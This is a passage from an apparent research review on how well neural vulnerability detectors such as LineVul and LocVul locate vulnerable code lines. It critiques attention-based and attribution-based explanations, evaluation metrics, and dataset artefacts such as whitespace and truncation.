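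This doesn't cancel out, because the vulnerable functions in this test are longer than the safe ones. Before truncation, they averaged 127 lines and the safe ones 35. Truncation narrows the gap, to about 25 and 20 lines if Wang and colleagues' average applies to the vulnerable functions. Lines in vulnerable functions would then still start with scores about a fifth lower. A ROC-AUC of 49.6% is therefore compatible with a ranking that works reasonably well inside each function.

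Computing the ROC-AUC within each vulnerable function and averaging the results would remove the problem, as would dividing each line's score by the average for its function. Top-k accuracy is the better guide here because it already compares lines only within a function. It shows no clear advantage over chance either.

The pooled figure also leaves out LineVul's function-level prediction, which normally determines whether a developer sees a ranking. However, pooling can't fully explain the poor results. LineVD, another detector trained on BigVul, scores lines with a classifier rather than attention, and it also had a ROC-AUC of 49.6%. New projects may be too different from BigVul for either detector to work well.

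### LineVul in a code editor

Developers can use LineVul through AIBugHunter, a Visual Studio Code extension that Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023) describe in *AIBUGHUNTER*. When a developer opens a C or C++ file, the extension splits it into functions, removes the comments and sends each function to LineVul. If LineVul flags a function, other models predict the vulnerability's type and severity, and a model called VulRepair proposes a repair. The editor underlines the suspicious line and offers the repair as a "Quick Fix".

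A developer who reads a list of ten lines benefits if any of them is vulnerable, but one who looks only at the underlined line depends on Top-1 accuracy. If the extension underlines the line with the highest attention score, LineVul's own evaluation suggests that this line will be vulnerable in about 10% of the functions that LineVul correctly flags.

Fu and colleagues asked 21 software practitioners about the extension. Between 47% and 86% found its predictions useful, depending on the type of prediction, and 90% said they would consider adopting it. These answers measure how useful the predictions seemed, which resembles plausibility more than accuracy. A separate user study with six practitioners found that the extension could save time on security analysis.

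Six people are too few to measure a saving in time precisely. The extension also describes the flaw and suggests a repair, so a saving could come from either of those and not from the underlined line. To isolate the effect of the ranking, researchers could give developers the same flagged functions with underlined lines chosen by attention, by length or at random, and compare how quickly and how often the developers find the flaw.

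False alarms are likely to matter more in an editor than in a test set, because most functions a developer opens are safe. Ding and colleagues therefore measured how many vulnerable functions a detector misses when it is allowed to flag at most 0.5% of the safe ones. CodeBERT missed 82% on BigVul and 89% on PrimeVul, even after training on the same dataset it was tested on.

Wang and colleagues expect that checking false alarms could make detectors like these, including their own, impractical as standalone tools. They instead used ANVIL's line scores to guide fuzzers, which are programs that run software on many altered inputs to make it fail. Keeping only the starting inputs that reached the most suspicious 10% of lines raised the average number of bugs triggered in 24 hours from 36.2 to 39.6. A fuzzer can use an imprecise ranking because a wrong guess uses computing time rather than a developer's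 attention. LineVul's scores might also guide fuzzers, but they would first have to be comparable between functions.

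## Whether detectors rely on the vulnerable lines

If an attribution method ranks the harmless `memcpy` first in `save_name`, either the method is wrong or the detector relied on that call. Top-k accuracy falls by the same amount in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Researchers have tried to do so by comparing several attribution methods on one detector and by editing the code to see whether the detector's prediction changes.

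### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues compare attributions with ground-truth lines using a score they call Detection Alignment. They first rescale the line scores to run from 0 to 1. If $r_l$ is the rescaled score of line $l$, and $g_l$ is 1 for a ground-truth line and 0 for any other, the alignment for one function is

$$\text{DA}=\frac{\sum_l\min(r_l,g_l)}{\sum_l\max(r_l,g_l)}=\frac{\sum_{l\in G}r_l}{|G|+\sum_{l\notin G}r_l}$$

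where $G$ is the set of ground-truth lines. The two fractions are equal because no $r_l$ exceeds 1. Alignment reaches 1 only if every vulnerable line scores 1 and every harmless line scores 0.

For example, suppose a method gives lines 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 of `save_name` scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 0.4, and gives the two brace lines 0. Line 4 is the only vulnerable line, so the alignment is 0.5/(1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 1 + 0.4) = 0.15. Swapping the scores of lines 4 and 5 ranks the vulnerable line first, which is the best possible ranking, but the alignment rises only to 1/2.8 = 0.36 because Detection Alignment also penalises a method for the relevance it gives to harmless lines.

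Pintore and colleagues computed it for LineVul, another detector built on CodeBERT, and a small version of CodeT5, a different pre-trained network. They tested all of them on BigVul:

| Detector | Training data | F1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | BigVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| CodeT5 | BigVul | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
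| CodeBERT | BigVul | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| LineVul | Devign | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| CodeT5 | Devign | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| CodeBERT | Devign | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |

They conclude that most of the correct verdicts were based on lines that are not vulnerable. That would follow if the attributions were faithful and 0.12 were a low score for a detector that relies on the right lines, but neither condition is certain.

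### What a score of 0.12 means

A method that marks every line as fully relevant doesn't locate the flaw, but it still scores above zero. If $m$ of a function's $n$ lines are vulnerable, the numerator is $m$ and the denominator is $m+(n-m)=n$, so the alignment is $m/n$, the share of vulnerable lines. The baseline for many functions is the average of these shares.

Pintore and colleagues do not give that average, but BigVul's quartiles (2.5%, 7% and 20%) imply that it lies between 7.4% and 32%. LineVul's 0.121 could therefore be well above or well below the score for marking everything. LineVul's average also includes the functions it misses, which count as 0. If it flags 86% of the vulnerable functions, its average over those is about 0.14, which is still within the range.

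In their example of the `strcpy` overflow, where a CodeBERT detector gave high relevance to a `memcpy` call, the `strcpy` line scored 0.354 and the harmless lines 7.39 in total, for an alignment of 0.042. The function has at least 19 lines, so marking all of them would score at most 0.053. If the `strcpy` line had scored 1, the maximum, and the other lines had stayed the same, the alignment would have been 1/8.39 = 0.119, almost exactly LineVul's average. A score near 0.12 can therefore come from a method that ranks the vulnerable line at the top but spreads a lot of relevance over the rest of the function.

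Their other example shows how the rule for missed functions can mislead. Every missed function gets an alignment of 0, whatever its attributions. But Pintore and colleagues say the 0 for one missed function, which has a memory-mapping flaw, is due to the high relevance of a harmless line.

Truncation also lowers the scores. A vulnerable line beyond the cut receives no relevance, but it adds 1 to the denominator if it remains in the ground truth. If this happens to half of a function's vulnerable lines, no method can score above 0.5 on that function.

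Some of the calculations are also in doubt. The journal version of the paper by Pintore and colleagues repeats the row-sum formula for attention, which can't be what their program computed. Its formula for integrated gradients leaves out the multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline. A CodeBERT detector trained on PrimeVul has an F1 of 0.17, so it must flag at least 9% of the vulnerable functions, yet its alignment from first-layer attention is 0.00004. For both figures to be right, its average alignment within the flagged functions would have to be below 0.0005, hundreds of times lower than for the other detectors.

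Comparing methods on the same detector avoids several of these problems, because the missed functions, the truncation and the share of vulnerable lines are the same for every method. For the two detectors with an F1 above 0.9, integrated gradients and AttnLRP align 21% to 37% less with the vulnerable lines than first-layer attention does. For the four weaker detectors, they align between 13% less and 3% more.

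We would expect this pattern if the strong detectors owed their high F1 to something other than the vulnerable lines, and if the methods that follow the output reflected this while first-layer attention did not. But the pattern comes from only six detectors. Rescaling could also have hurt the other two methods through its handling of negative scores, which attention never produces. Pintore and colleagues partly address this concern by repeating the calculation with absolute values, which gave very similar results.

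### Integrated gradients and comment lines

In *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski used integrated gradients to look for biases in BigVul. Their retrained LineVul had an F1 of 92% and correctly flagged 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions. They summed the token scores on each line of these functions and treated a line as contributing to the verdict if its total was positive. By this criterion, 62% of the vulnerable lines contributed.

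They infer that in the other 38% of cases LineVul did not base its predictions on the vulnerable lines. (The abstract gives 43% without explaining the difference.) But the percentage is of lines, not predictions. If a fix changes three lines and only one of them contains the flaw, LineVul could rely only on that line and the other two would still count against it.

Al Debeyan and colleagues do not report what share of *all* lines had a positive total. If it was also about 62%, the vulnerable lines were no more likely than other lines to have a positive total. Integrated gradients doesn't fix this share in advance, because a few lines with large totals can produce the same sum as many lines with small ones.

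The 62% figure is also hard to reconcile with another of their findings, that 69% of BigVul's vulnerable lines (later given as 68%) fall outside the 512-token window. A line that the network never receives can't contribute, so at most 31% could contribute positively if the flagged functions were typical. Either the 62% covers only lines inside the window, or the flagged functions are much shorter than most.

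They also found that in 39% of the correctly flagged functions, at least one comment line had a positive total. Comments do not affect what a program does, so a detector that used them would be relying on a spurious feature, which predicts the label without causing the vulnerability. But a function could easily have one positive comment line by chance. If each comment line independently had an even chance of a positive total, 87.5% of functions with three comment lines would have at least one.

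Al Debeyan and colleagues then cleaned the data. They removed all comments and added repaired versions of the vulnerable functions to the safe examples. They also dropped vulnerable functions that no longer differed from their repaired versions, which left 7,716 of the original 10,900. F1 rose from 92% to 96%, and the share of vulnerable lines with a positive total rose from 62% to 68%.

They present this as an improvement in the detector, and it may be one. But they tested it on cleaned data that had lost 29% of its vulnerable functions, so the test may simply have become easier. The 98% precision is also surprisingly high if the test included repaired functions, which can be nearly identical to vulnerable ones. LineVul might have learned to recognise the flaws, or the two groups might differ in some way that the cleaning did not remove.

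### White space

There is a good candidate for such a difference. In its main comparison of detectors, *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) found an F1 of only 0.27 for LineVul on BigVul, far below the published 0.91. To find the cause, the researchers first reproduced LineVul's result on its original data. They then applied their own cleaning steps to those data and retrained the detector, and did the same for UniXcoder, another pre-trained network. These are the F1 scores:

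| Functions | LineVul | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Blank lines removed | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Comments removed | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Spaces at the start and end of lines removed | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Removing comments made little difference, so LineVul doesn't seem to rely on them, even though integrated gradients often gives them a positive score. Removing the spaces around each line cut LineVul's F1 by more than half.

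In *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) reported nearly the same figure. When they separated all the tokens of each function with single spaces before training, LineVul's F1 on BigVul was 0.39, and CodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5 scored between 0.40 and 0.41. Spacing may also explain why Pintore and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 for LineVul but 0.40 for CodeBERT, although LineVul is a fine-tuned CodeBERT. If their CodeBERT detector discarded the original spacing and LineVul kept it, we would expect a gap of about this size.

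These experiments are some of the best evidence about what LineVul uses because they need no attribution method. Spaces at the ends of lines almost never affect what C code does, and indentation mostly repeats what the braces show about which statements belong together. The network was trained on the same kind of text it was tested on, so unfamiliar input can't explain the fall. The most likely explanation is that spacing in BigVul differs between vulnerable and safe functions, perhaps because of how its creators collected them. Neither paper identifies the difference.

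Indentation is spread across almost the whole function. If LineVul flagged `save_name` because of how its lines are indented, a faithful attribution would give some relevance to lines 3 to 6 and would not favour line 4. It would align poorly with the ground truth even though it accurately reflected what the model relied on.

### Removing the flaw and keeping the rest

Another way to avoid attribution methods is to repair a function and check whether the detector's prediction changes. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, did this with five detectors, including LineVul. They trained the detectors on SARD, a collection of test programs in which comments mark each flaw.

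Take a function that reserves 10 bytes and then copies 40 bytes into them. Das and colleagues' program makes two kinds of small edit:

- To keep the flaw, it reserves 9 bytes instead of 10, or copies 41 instead of 40.
- To remove the flaw, it reserves 40 bytes, or copies only 10.

A detector that relies on the flaw should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the flaw and change it when a repair removes the flaw. On average, only about 2% of the flaw-preserving edits changed the verdict, but about 84% of the repairs also left it unchanged. LineVul's recall hardly changed, but its precision fell by 20% to 60% for nine of the ten kinds of flaw because it kept flagging repaired code. Das and colleagues checked a sample of 363 files by hand to make sure that the repairs removed the flaws.

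The result shows that these detectors usually did not base their verdicts on whether the sizes matched, but they may still have used the vulnerable line. A detector might flag the function simply because it copies memory, without comparing the sizes. An attribution that ranked the copying line first would then be faithful and identify the right line, even though the detector could not tell a dangerous copy from a safe one. A ranking can therefore be accurate and faithful without proving that the detector recognises the flaw.

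Das and colleagues also changed features unrelated to the flaws. Replacing names with neutral symbols lowered LineVul's precision by more than 67%, while changing the indentation affected precision and recall by no more than 1%. On BigVul, however, layout matters a great deal. The spurious features a detector learns thus seem to depend on its training data, so an explanation method that is faithful for a detector trained on one dataset may need checking again for a detector trained on another.

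### Attention to suspicious statements

Steenhoek and colleagues asked whether detectors at least focus on the kinds of code where flaws occur. They listed operations that commonly cause bugs, such as `strcpy`, `strlen` and `free` calls, array accesses, and arithmetic that might overflow, and called the statements containing them potentially vulnerable. The list is deliberately broad. In `save_name`, it would cover the `strcpy` on line 4, but also lines 5 and 6, because both use `->` to access a field of `u`.

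They compared these statements with three things: the average result of four attribution tools, the attention weights, and an estimate of how the network's focus moves from token to token. If $B$ is the set of tokens in the potentially vulnerable statements, they took an equally large set $M$ of the highest-ranked tokens and calculated

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|M\cap B|}{|M\cup B|}$$

The median overlap was between 10% and 20% for both the attribution tools and attention, and at most about 10% for the estimate of moving focus. Some attention heads had a much higher overlap, up to 40% on BigVul.

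The share of the highest-ranked tokens that belong to potentially vulnerable statements is higher than these overlap figures. Because the two sets have the same size, an overlap of 20% means a share of 33%, and an overlap of 10% means a share of 18%. Tokens chosen at random would give the same shares if the statements made up 33% or 18% of the code. Steenhoek and colleagues don't report how much of the code the statements make up, so we can't tell whether the highest-ranked tokens fall in them more often than chance would predict.

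The result for bug paths is more informative. A bug path is a sequence of statements that leads to a flaw, such as the creation of `buf` followed by the copy into it. The labels in one dataset, D2A, came from paths reported by Infer, a program that analyses code without running it. A detector trained on D2A would therefore benefit greatly from finding these paths, but the median overlap stayed below 7% whichever method Steenhoek and colleagues used. The detectors' F1 on D2A was modest, between 0.57 and 0.68, so they may not have learned to find the paths.

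In a further experiment, they copied the potentially vulnerable statements to the start of each function to draw the network's attention to them. Across the models and datasets, the overlap with attention rose by 51% to 232%. Part of the rise is automatic, because they counted the copied tokens as part of $B$, and a larger $B$ is more likely to overlap with the tokens that receive attention. The extra attention to suspicious code did not reliably improve detection. LineVul's F1 fell from 0.39 to 0.36 on BigVul, although it rose on two of the other three datasets.

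Attention seems to identify vulnerable lines better in simpler programs. In *Can Deep Learning Models Learn the Vulnerable Patterns for Vulnerability Detection?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues trained four attention-based models on synthetic Java code and labelled the relevant lines by hand. All four had an F1 above 95%, and their attention fell on the labelled lines "to some extent", most clearly in a model that represents code as a graph.

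However, their data preparation makes these lines easier to hit. It keeps only statements linked by data flow, which shrinks a 19-line method in one of their examples to three statements. Picking one of the three at random would find the labelled line a third of the time. Marchetto (2024) likewise found that the features detectors use only partly match the causes of vulnerabilities.

### When the detector and the crash disagree

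Ground-truth lines taken from fixes have their own problems, so *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing explanations against real crashes. The lines an explanation highlights are given to a directed fuzzer, which aims its inputs at them. The paper then measures how many crashes the fuzzer finds per path explored, how many highlighted lines run before a crash, and how many statements separate those lines from the crash.

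One of their examples is a flaw in the XML library Libxml2. A function counts the characters in a string, and if the string is long enough, an overflow that starts on line 6 makes the count negative. A second function uses that count to reserve memory on line 26, reserves too little, and crashes on line 31 when it copies data there. The fix only adds a check on lines 24 and 25, so BigVul's method would label no line as vulnerable.

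Ganz and colleagues compared explanations of ReVeal, a detector that processes code as a graph. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, highlighted lines 6 and 8. Removing those lines stopped ReVeal from flagging the code. GNNExplainer highlighted code close to the crash, but removing line 26 did not change ReVeal's prediction.

Ganz and colleagues think this shows why deletion tests are misleading. They call an explanation veracious if the highlighted lines correspond to the actual vulnerability, and argue that this matters more to a security analyst than how the detector responds to deletions. That is reasonable for someone who has to fix the bug. But the deletion test is more relevant to finding out what ReVeal relied on, and SmoothGrad does better on that test.

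The example has two weaknesses. Line 6 is where the count increases, so removing it also removes the overflow, and ReVeal might have changed its prediction for the right reason. Also, one test removed two lines and the other only one. Still, the ranking of the two explanations reverses depending on whether we judge them by how well they explain the crash or the detector's prediction.

This also happened more generally in the experiments, where criteria based on the detector's own responses gave inconsistent results, while the fuzzing criteria favoured explanation methods designed for graphs, contrary to earlier studies. In the Libxml2 example, LineVul's highlighted lines were closer to the crash than GNNExplainer's, although LineVul highlighted more lines. This also supports using attention for localisation, but it does not show why LineVul flagged the code.

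### A better ranking can be a worse explanation

Fu and Tantithamthavorn chose attention over integrated gradients because it ranked a vulnerable line in the top ten more often. Attention could score higher on this measure and still be the less faithful method.

A detector might correctly flag 100 functions, 80 because of their layout and 20 because of the vulnerable line. A perfectly faithful explanation method would rank the vulnerable line first in those 20, and in the other 80 only by luck. A method that ignores the detector and always ranks the longest line with a function call first might find the vulnerable line in 40 functions. It would then do better at localisation than the faithful method, unless the faithful method found at least 20 more by luck, even though it would give the wrong reason for most of the verdicts.

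Several findings suggest that LineVul relies less on the vulnerable lines than Fu and Tantithamthavorn assumed. It loses most of its F1 on BigVul without the original spacing. Imgrund and colleagues' three versions of LineVul located vulnerable lines about equally well, although they differed widely in how well they classified functions. In Pintore and colleagues' results, explanation methods that track a detector's output align less well with the vulnerable lines than attention does, especially for the detectors with the highest F1.

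This evidence does not prove that integrated gradients is the more faithful method for LineVul. It would also find fewer vulnerable lines if its scores were noisier, and a very confident detector might add to that noise. The localisation results cannot settle which method is more faithful, because a method can locate vulnerable lines more accurately by highlighting code that the detector did not use.

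### What can be said for attention

A defender of attention as an explanation could point out that LineVul's ranking beat a random order on BigVul, perhaps because fine-tuning increased attention on code that helps identify vulnerable functions.

The white-space experiments do not rule this out. Even without the original spacing, LineVul has an F1 of about 0.40, compared with 0.11 for flagging every function, so it must be learning something from the code itself. Attention might reflect this knowledge even in functions that LineVul classified by their layout. The ranking would then show which code LineVul has learned to associate with vulnerabilities, and a developer would probably find that more useful than an accurate report that the prediction depended on indentation.

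This is a good defence of the ranking, but it requires giving up the claim that the ranking explains individual verdicts. It also works only if fine-tuning, rather than line length, explains the match. That is doubtful, because the BigVul and Devign versions of LineVul have nearly equal alignment.

A fairer test of attention would use a LineVul trained on functions with uniform spacing, so that its predictions could not depend on layout. Researchers could take the functions it flags in which attention and integrated gradients rank different lines highest, replace each of those lines in turn with a harmless one of the same length, and record how far the probability of "vulnerable" falls. If it fell further for the lines ranked highest by attention than for those ranked highest by integrated gradients or for random lines of similar length, this would be the first direct evidence on this task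 that attention is faithful.

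## Finding vulnerable lines with trained attention or without attention

LineVul uses the detector's attention weights directly, although the detector's training did not reward weights that point to a flaw. Some later methods train another model to interpret the weights or to produce better ones. Others ignore attention and learn from labelled lines. Several of these methods find vulnerable lines more accurately than raw attention does, but that does not mean they better explain a detector's prediction.

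### LOVA

In *If LLMs Would Just Look*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first inserted a vulnerability at line 70 of a program and asked a large language model which lines were vulnerable. The model wrongly named lines 18, 82 and 92. Those three lines had received more attention than the others, while line 70 had received little. The attention weights therefore matched the model's answer rather than the location of the flaw, as we would expect from a faithful explanation of a wrong answer.

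They then added an instruction to pay attention to line 70. Attention to the line rose sharply, and the model found the flaw. In the original program, which did not have the flaw, the same instruction raised attention to line 70 only a little, and the model did not flag it.

Their method, LOVA, repeats this for every line:

1. Number the lines and run the model once on a plain prompt.
2. For each line, run the model again with an instruction to pay attention to that line number.
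3. From each run, take the attention that the prompt's last token gives to every other token. Add it up over heads and over the tokens of each line, but keep the layers separate.
4. Subtract the plain run's values from the highlighted run's, and keep only the differences for the highlighted line and for the lines of the instruction.
5. Give the differences for all lines, in order, to a small recurrent network trained to predict which lines have a vulnerable label.

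These models generate text from left to right, so the last token's final vector determines the first word of the answer. LOVA therefore uses the attention from that position, whereas LineVul adds up the attention from all positions. Step 3 also greatly reduces the amount of data. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about half a billion attention weights in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads. If the instruction takes up five lines, LOVA reduces these to 6 × 32 = 192 numbers per highlighted line. However, it needs one run per line plus one more, so a function of 60 lines needs 61 runs.

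Li and colleagues compared LOVA with several ways of prompting the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the vulnerable lines. The table gives the best prompting result for each measure:

| Dataset | Average lines | F1, LOVA | F1, best prompting | Top-1, LOVA | Top-1, best prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul functions | 60 | 19.5 | 13.9 | 24.5% | 23.0% |
| C files | 230 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 35.8% | 7.3% |
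| Java methods | 23 | 34.6 | 22.1 | 56.2% | 35.4% |
| Python files | 203 | 18.1 | 6.5 | 19.6% | 15.5% |
| Smart contracts | 119 | 80.0 | 35.1 | 81.3% | 38.3% |

The journal version, *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Localization* (2026), reports improvements of up to 5.3 and 14.6 times, but these figures compare LOVA with the weaker prompts. LOVA's improvements over the best prompt on the same two datasets are 2.6 and 2.3 times.

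The new title also overstates the role of attention. The recurrent network learned from labelled lines in four fifths of each dataset, while the prompted model had no such training, so some of LOVA's lead must come from those labels. On BigVul, the lead in Top-1 accuracy is also small: 1.5 percentage points with Llama and 0.5 points with both Mistral 7B and Phi 3.5.

The ablations don't separate the two contributions. On BigVul, F1 falls from 19.5 to 17.6 when markers in the code replace the line numbers, to 18.0 when the classifier classifies each line without its neighbours, and to 15.0 when simple averaging replaces steps 3 and 4. All three variants still train a classifier on attention. Li and colleagues mention that adding up the attention changes would give a rough ranking without a classifier, but report no results for it.

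A more informative control would train the same network on only the length and position of each line. LOVA's inputs may well contain the length, because step 3 adds up attention over a line's tokens, and the network can learn positions because it receives the lines in order. LOVA's Top-1 accuracy is higher on C files than on BigVul functions, although the files are almost four times as long and have only slightly more vulnerable lines (five on average, compared with four). Recognising flaws should be harder in the longer files, so the network may have learned some regularity of the C dataset instead.

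Even a perfect LOVA would not explain the model's answers, because its classifier is trained to predict labelled lines. In the opening experiment, it should therefore learn to discount the attention to lines 18, 82 and 92, even though that attention matched the model's output. The learned head coefficients in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* are more likely to be faithful because they are trained to predict how deletions affect the model's output.

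### The Bug Attention Probe

Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025), in *Where's the Bug?*, train new attention weights without any line labels. They run a language model with fixed parameters on a piece of code and take the token vectors from one of its layers. A small added network, the Bug Attention Probe, then learns to predict from these vectors whether the code has a bug. It consists of one attention layer and a feed-forward network that reads the last token's vector. If $a_{m,T,j}$ is the weight that the last token $T$ gives to token $j$ in head $m$ of the $M$ heads, the score of line $\ell$ is

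$$S_\ell=\sum_{j\in\ell}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}a_{m,T,j}$$

This formula resembles LineVul's, but the weights have a different role in the prediction. Unlike LineVul, the probe uses only the row of the token its classifier reads, and no later attention layer can redistribute the information. Since the language model's parameters stay fixed, training the probe to detect bugs also directly pushes these weights to select useful tokens.

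However, a token can be useful to the probe without being part of the bug. The language model has already mixed information between tokens, and because it processes text from left to right, that information can only move to later tokens. In `save_name`, the vector for the closing brace could encode that line 4 copies a string of unknown length into 24 bytes. The probe could then detect the overflow by attending to the brace. Summing over a line's tokens also still favours long lines.

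Stein and colleagues tested the probe on eight datasets of Python, Java and C code, with Llama 3.2 11B as the fixed model. They compared it with GridLoc, an earlier attention probe, and with a linear probe, which scores each token separately and uses no attention. They also included WELL, which fine-tunes a whole model to detect bugs and reads that model's own attention, much as LineVul does. The table gives Top-1 accuracy. Defects4J contains real Java bugs, and the two Juliet datasets contain synthetic vulnerabilities:

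| Method | Average of eight | Defects4J | Juliet, C | Juliet, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random line | 8.7% | 14.4% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Prompting GPT-4o | 18.1% | 24.9% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Linear probe | 20.3% | 27.9% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| WELL with CodeBERT | 22.6% | 9.0% | 5.9% | 21.6% |
| WELL with Llama 3.2 11B | 6.7% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GridLoc | 26.6% | 29.1% | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| Bug Attention Probe | 35.0% | 33.4% | 21.7% | 9.6% |

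LOVA lacks a control like the linear probe, which learns from the same labels and the same fixed model as the Bug Attention Probe. The Bug Attention Probe's lead over the linear probe therefore suggests that learning where to attend helps.

WELL with CodeBERT is the method here most similar to LineVul, and its results vary widely. It is the best method on the Java vulnerabilities, no better than picking a line at random on the C vulnerabilities, and worse than random on Defects4J. On three of the eight datasets, WELL with Llama never ranks a buggy line first, which is too poor a result to be chance. An attention sink could explain this result. If the first token receives most of the attention, the first line will always rank first, and the first line of a function seldom contains the bug.

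Stein and colleagues define a bug as being on a line if changing that line would remove the bug. The same counterfactual approach could test faithfulness, by changing the highest-ranked line and recording whether the probe's verdict changes, whether or not the bug is gone. Their experiments cover accuracy, efficiency, bugs that span several lines and generalisation, but do not include this test. Even if the probe passed, the weights would explain the probe's verdict, not an answer that the underlying language model gave to a prompt.

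### Training on labelled lines

Some vulnerability models learn from labelled lines, as Bugsplorer does for ordinary defects. LineVD is an early example. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues describe it as a graph network trained on labelled statements to classify each line of a flagged function.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Vulnerability Localization with Large Language Models*, tried this with a range of pre-trained networks. (They are not the group behind DietCode.) They used vulnerable functions from BigVul and trained each network either to classify every line or to generate the numbers and text of the vulnerable lines. These are the line-level F1 scores:

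| Network | Classifying, all lines | Generating, all lines | Classifying, lines within 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 54.1 | – | 82.9 |
| CodeT5 | 63.0 | 50.9 | 86.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 82.0 | 44.8 | 87.3 |

LineVul is built on CodeBERT, which reaches a precision of 90% when trained with line labels, so LineVul's modest line rankings don't reflect a limit of the network. CodeBERT's main weakness is its 512-token window. Zhang and colleagues largely removed that weakness for CodeT5 by moving an overlapping window along the function in both training and use, which raised CodeT5's F1 on all lines to 87.0.

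These scores are suspiciously high for data this poorly labelled. Croft and colleagues judged only 54% of BigVul's vulnerable labels correct, yet CodeBERT finds 77% of the labelled lines within its window. If mislabelled functions contain a proportional share of those lines, at least 23 of the 77 percentage points come from functions with no relevant flaw. Near-copies in the training data, or projects' editing habits, would explain that overlap better than knowledge of vulnerabilities. On projects absent from the training data, CodeT5's precision fell from 90% to 83%, and CodeLlama's recall fell from 76% to 55%.

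LocVul, by Kalouptsoglou and colleagues, is also trained on BigVul's line labels. A fine-tuned CodeBERT first flags functions as vulnerable, and CodeT5 then generates the text of the lines it predicts are vulnerable. CodeT5 sometimes generates a line that is not in the function, such as `copyString(buffer, input);` in place of `strcpy(buffer, input);`, so LocVul replaces each such line with the most similar line in the function. The function's remaining lines follow in their original order. For about 60% of vulnerable functions, the generated lines exactly match the labelled ones.

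This result is hard to reconcile with that of a similar system, *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026). *X-LocVul* reports that 91% of the lines CodeT5 generated did not exactly match any source line, even after normalisation. In LocVul, skipping the replacement step lowered Top-10 accuracy by only 2.2 points, so most of its generated lines must have been usable as they were. Le and Huynh did not keep their individual predictions, so nobody can trace the difference. Their Top-1 accuracy was 84% when they matched each generated line to the most similar source line, but they stress that this step only guarantees that the result is a real line, which may not be the right one.

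### Why LocVul's lead varies so much

Kalouptsoglou and colleagues compared LocVul with their own implementation of LineVul's attention ranking, averaging over ten random seeds:

| Measure | LocVul | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 accuracy | 82.8% | 71.4% |
| Share of a function's vulnerable lines in the top ten | 79.0% | 57.7% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 79.4% | 43.6% |
| Median false alarms before the first vulnerable line | 0 | 2 |
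| Effort@20%Recall (lower is better) | 0.57% | 0.61% |
| Recall@1%LOC | 29.8% | 28.6% |

LocVul leads attention by 36 points on mean reciprocal rank but by only about one point on top-10 accuracy, which counts a vulnerable line in tenth place as much as one in first. The reciprocal rank is 1 for first place and at most 0.5 for any other. LocVul averaged 79.4% with a vulnerable line in the top ten for only 82.8% of functions, so it must have put one first in at least 76% of all functions. By the same arithmetic, attention did so in at most 41%.

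Recall@1%LOC depends heavily on which functions are chosen, and the same CodeBERT classifier chooses them for both methods. Like Effort@20%Recall, it also pools the lines of the whole test set, whereas the first four measures in the table give every function equal weight. If nine functions have one vulnerable line each and a tenth has 41, the tenth contains 82% of the vulnerable lines. If a fix rewrote most of that function, almost any ordering of its lines will find them, and LocVul gains little by locating the vulnerable lines in the other nine.

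A perfect ranking would find about 90% of the vulnerable lines within the 1% limit, so the limit is not what keeps the two methods from finding more. The limit allows about 5,000 lines in Fu and Tantithamthavorn's test set. Vulnerable functions in Zhang and colleagues' version of BigVul average 5.2 labelled lines, so a test set with 1,055 such functions would have about 5,500. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues do not describe how they merged the functions into one list. This step could affect the results, because LocVul orders the lines within each function but produces no scores to compare between functions.

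The difference is small but fairly consistent across seeds. For the accuracy measures, the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.00098, the lowest possible with ten pairs of results, so LocVul did better with every seed. For Recall@1%LOC, the p-value was 0.014, so attention did better with at least one seed.

LocVul does not explain the detector, because CodeT5 never receives CodeBERT's prediction or any of its internal values. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues present this separation as an advantage, since CodeT5 does not inherit false patterns that CodeBERT has learned. CodeT5 can still learn false patterns of its own from the line labels. If CodeBERT flags a function because of its white space, LocVul will return a plausible line without indicating the real reason.

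### Disabling parts of a model

Finding that reason requires an intervention on the model that produced the verdict. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, did this for Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google with 26 layers and 8 heads per layer. They gave it 472 functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable, without fine-tuning it. To find important heads, they compared attention in functions that the model classified correctly:

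$$I_h=(\bar m_{\text{vul}}-\bar m_{\text{safe}})+0.5\,(\bar H_{\text{safe}}-\bar H_{\text{vul}})$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average of head $h$'s largest attention weight, and $\bar H$ is the average entropy of its weights, which is higher when attention is more spread out. A head therefore gets a negative score if its attention is more concentrated when it processes safe code than when it processes vulnerable code. For example, if the average largest weight is 0.3 on vulnerable code and 0.6 on safe code, and the average entropies are 3.0 and 2.6, the score is −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5.

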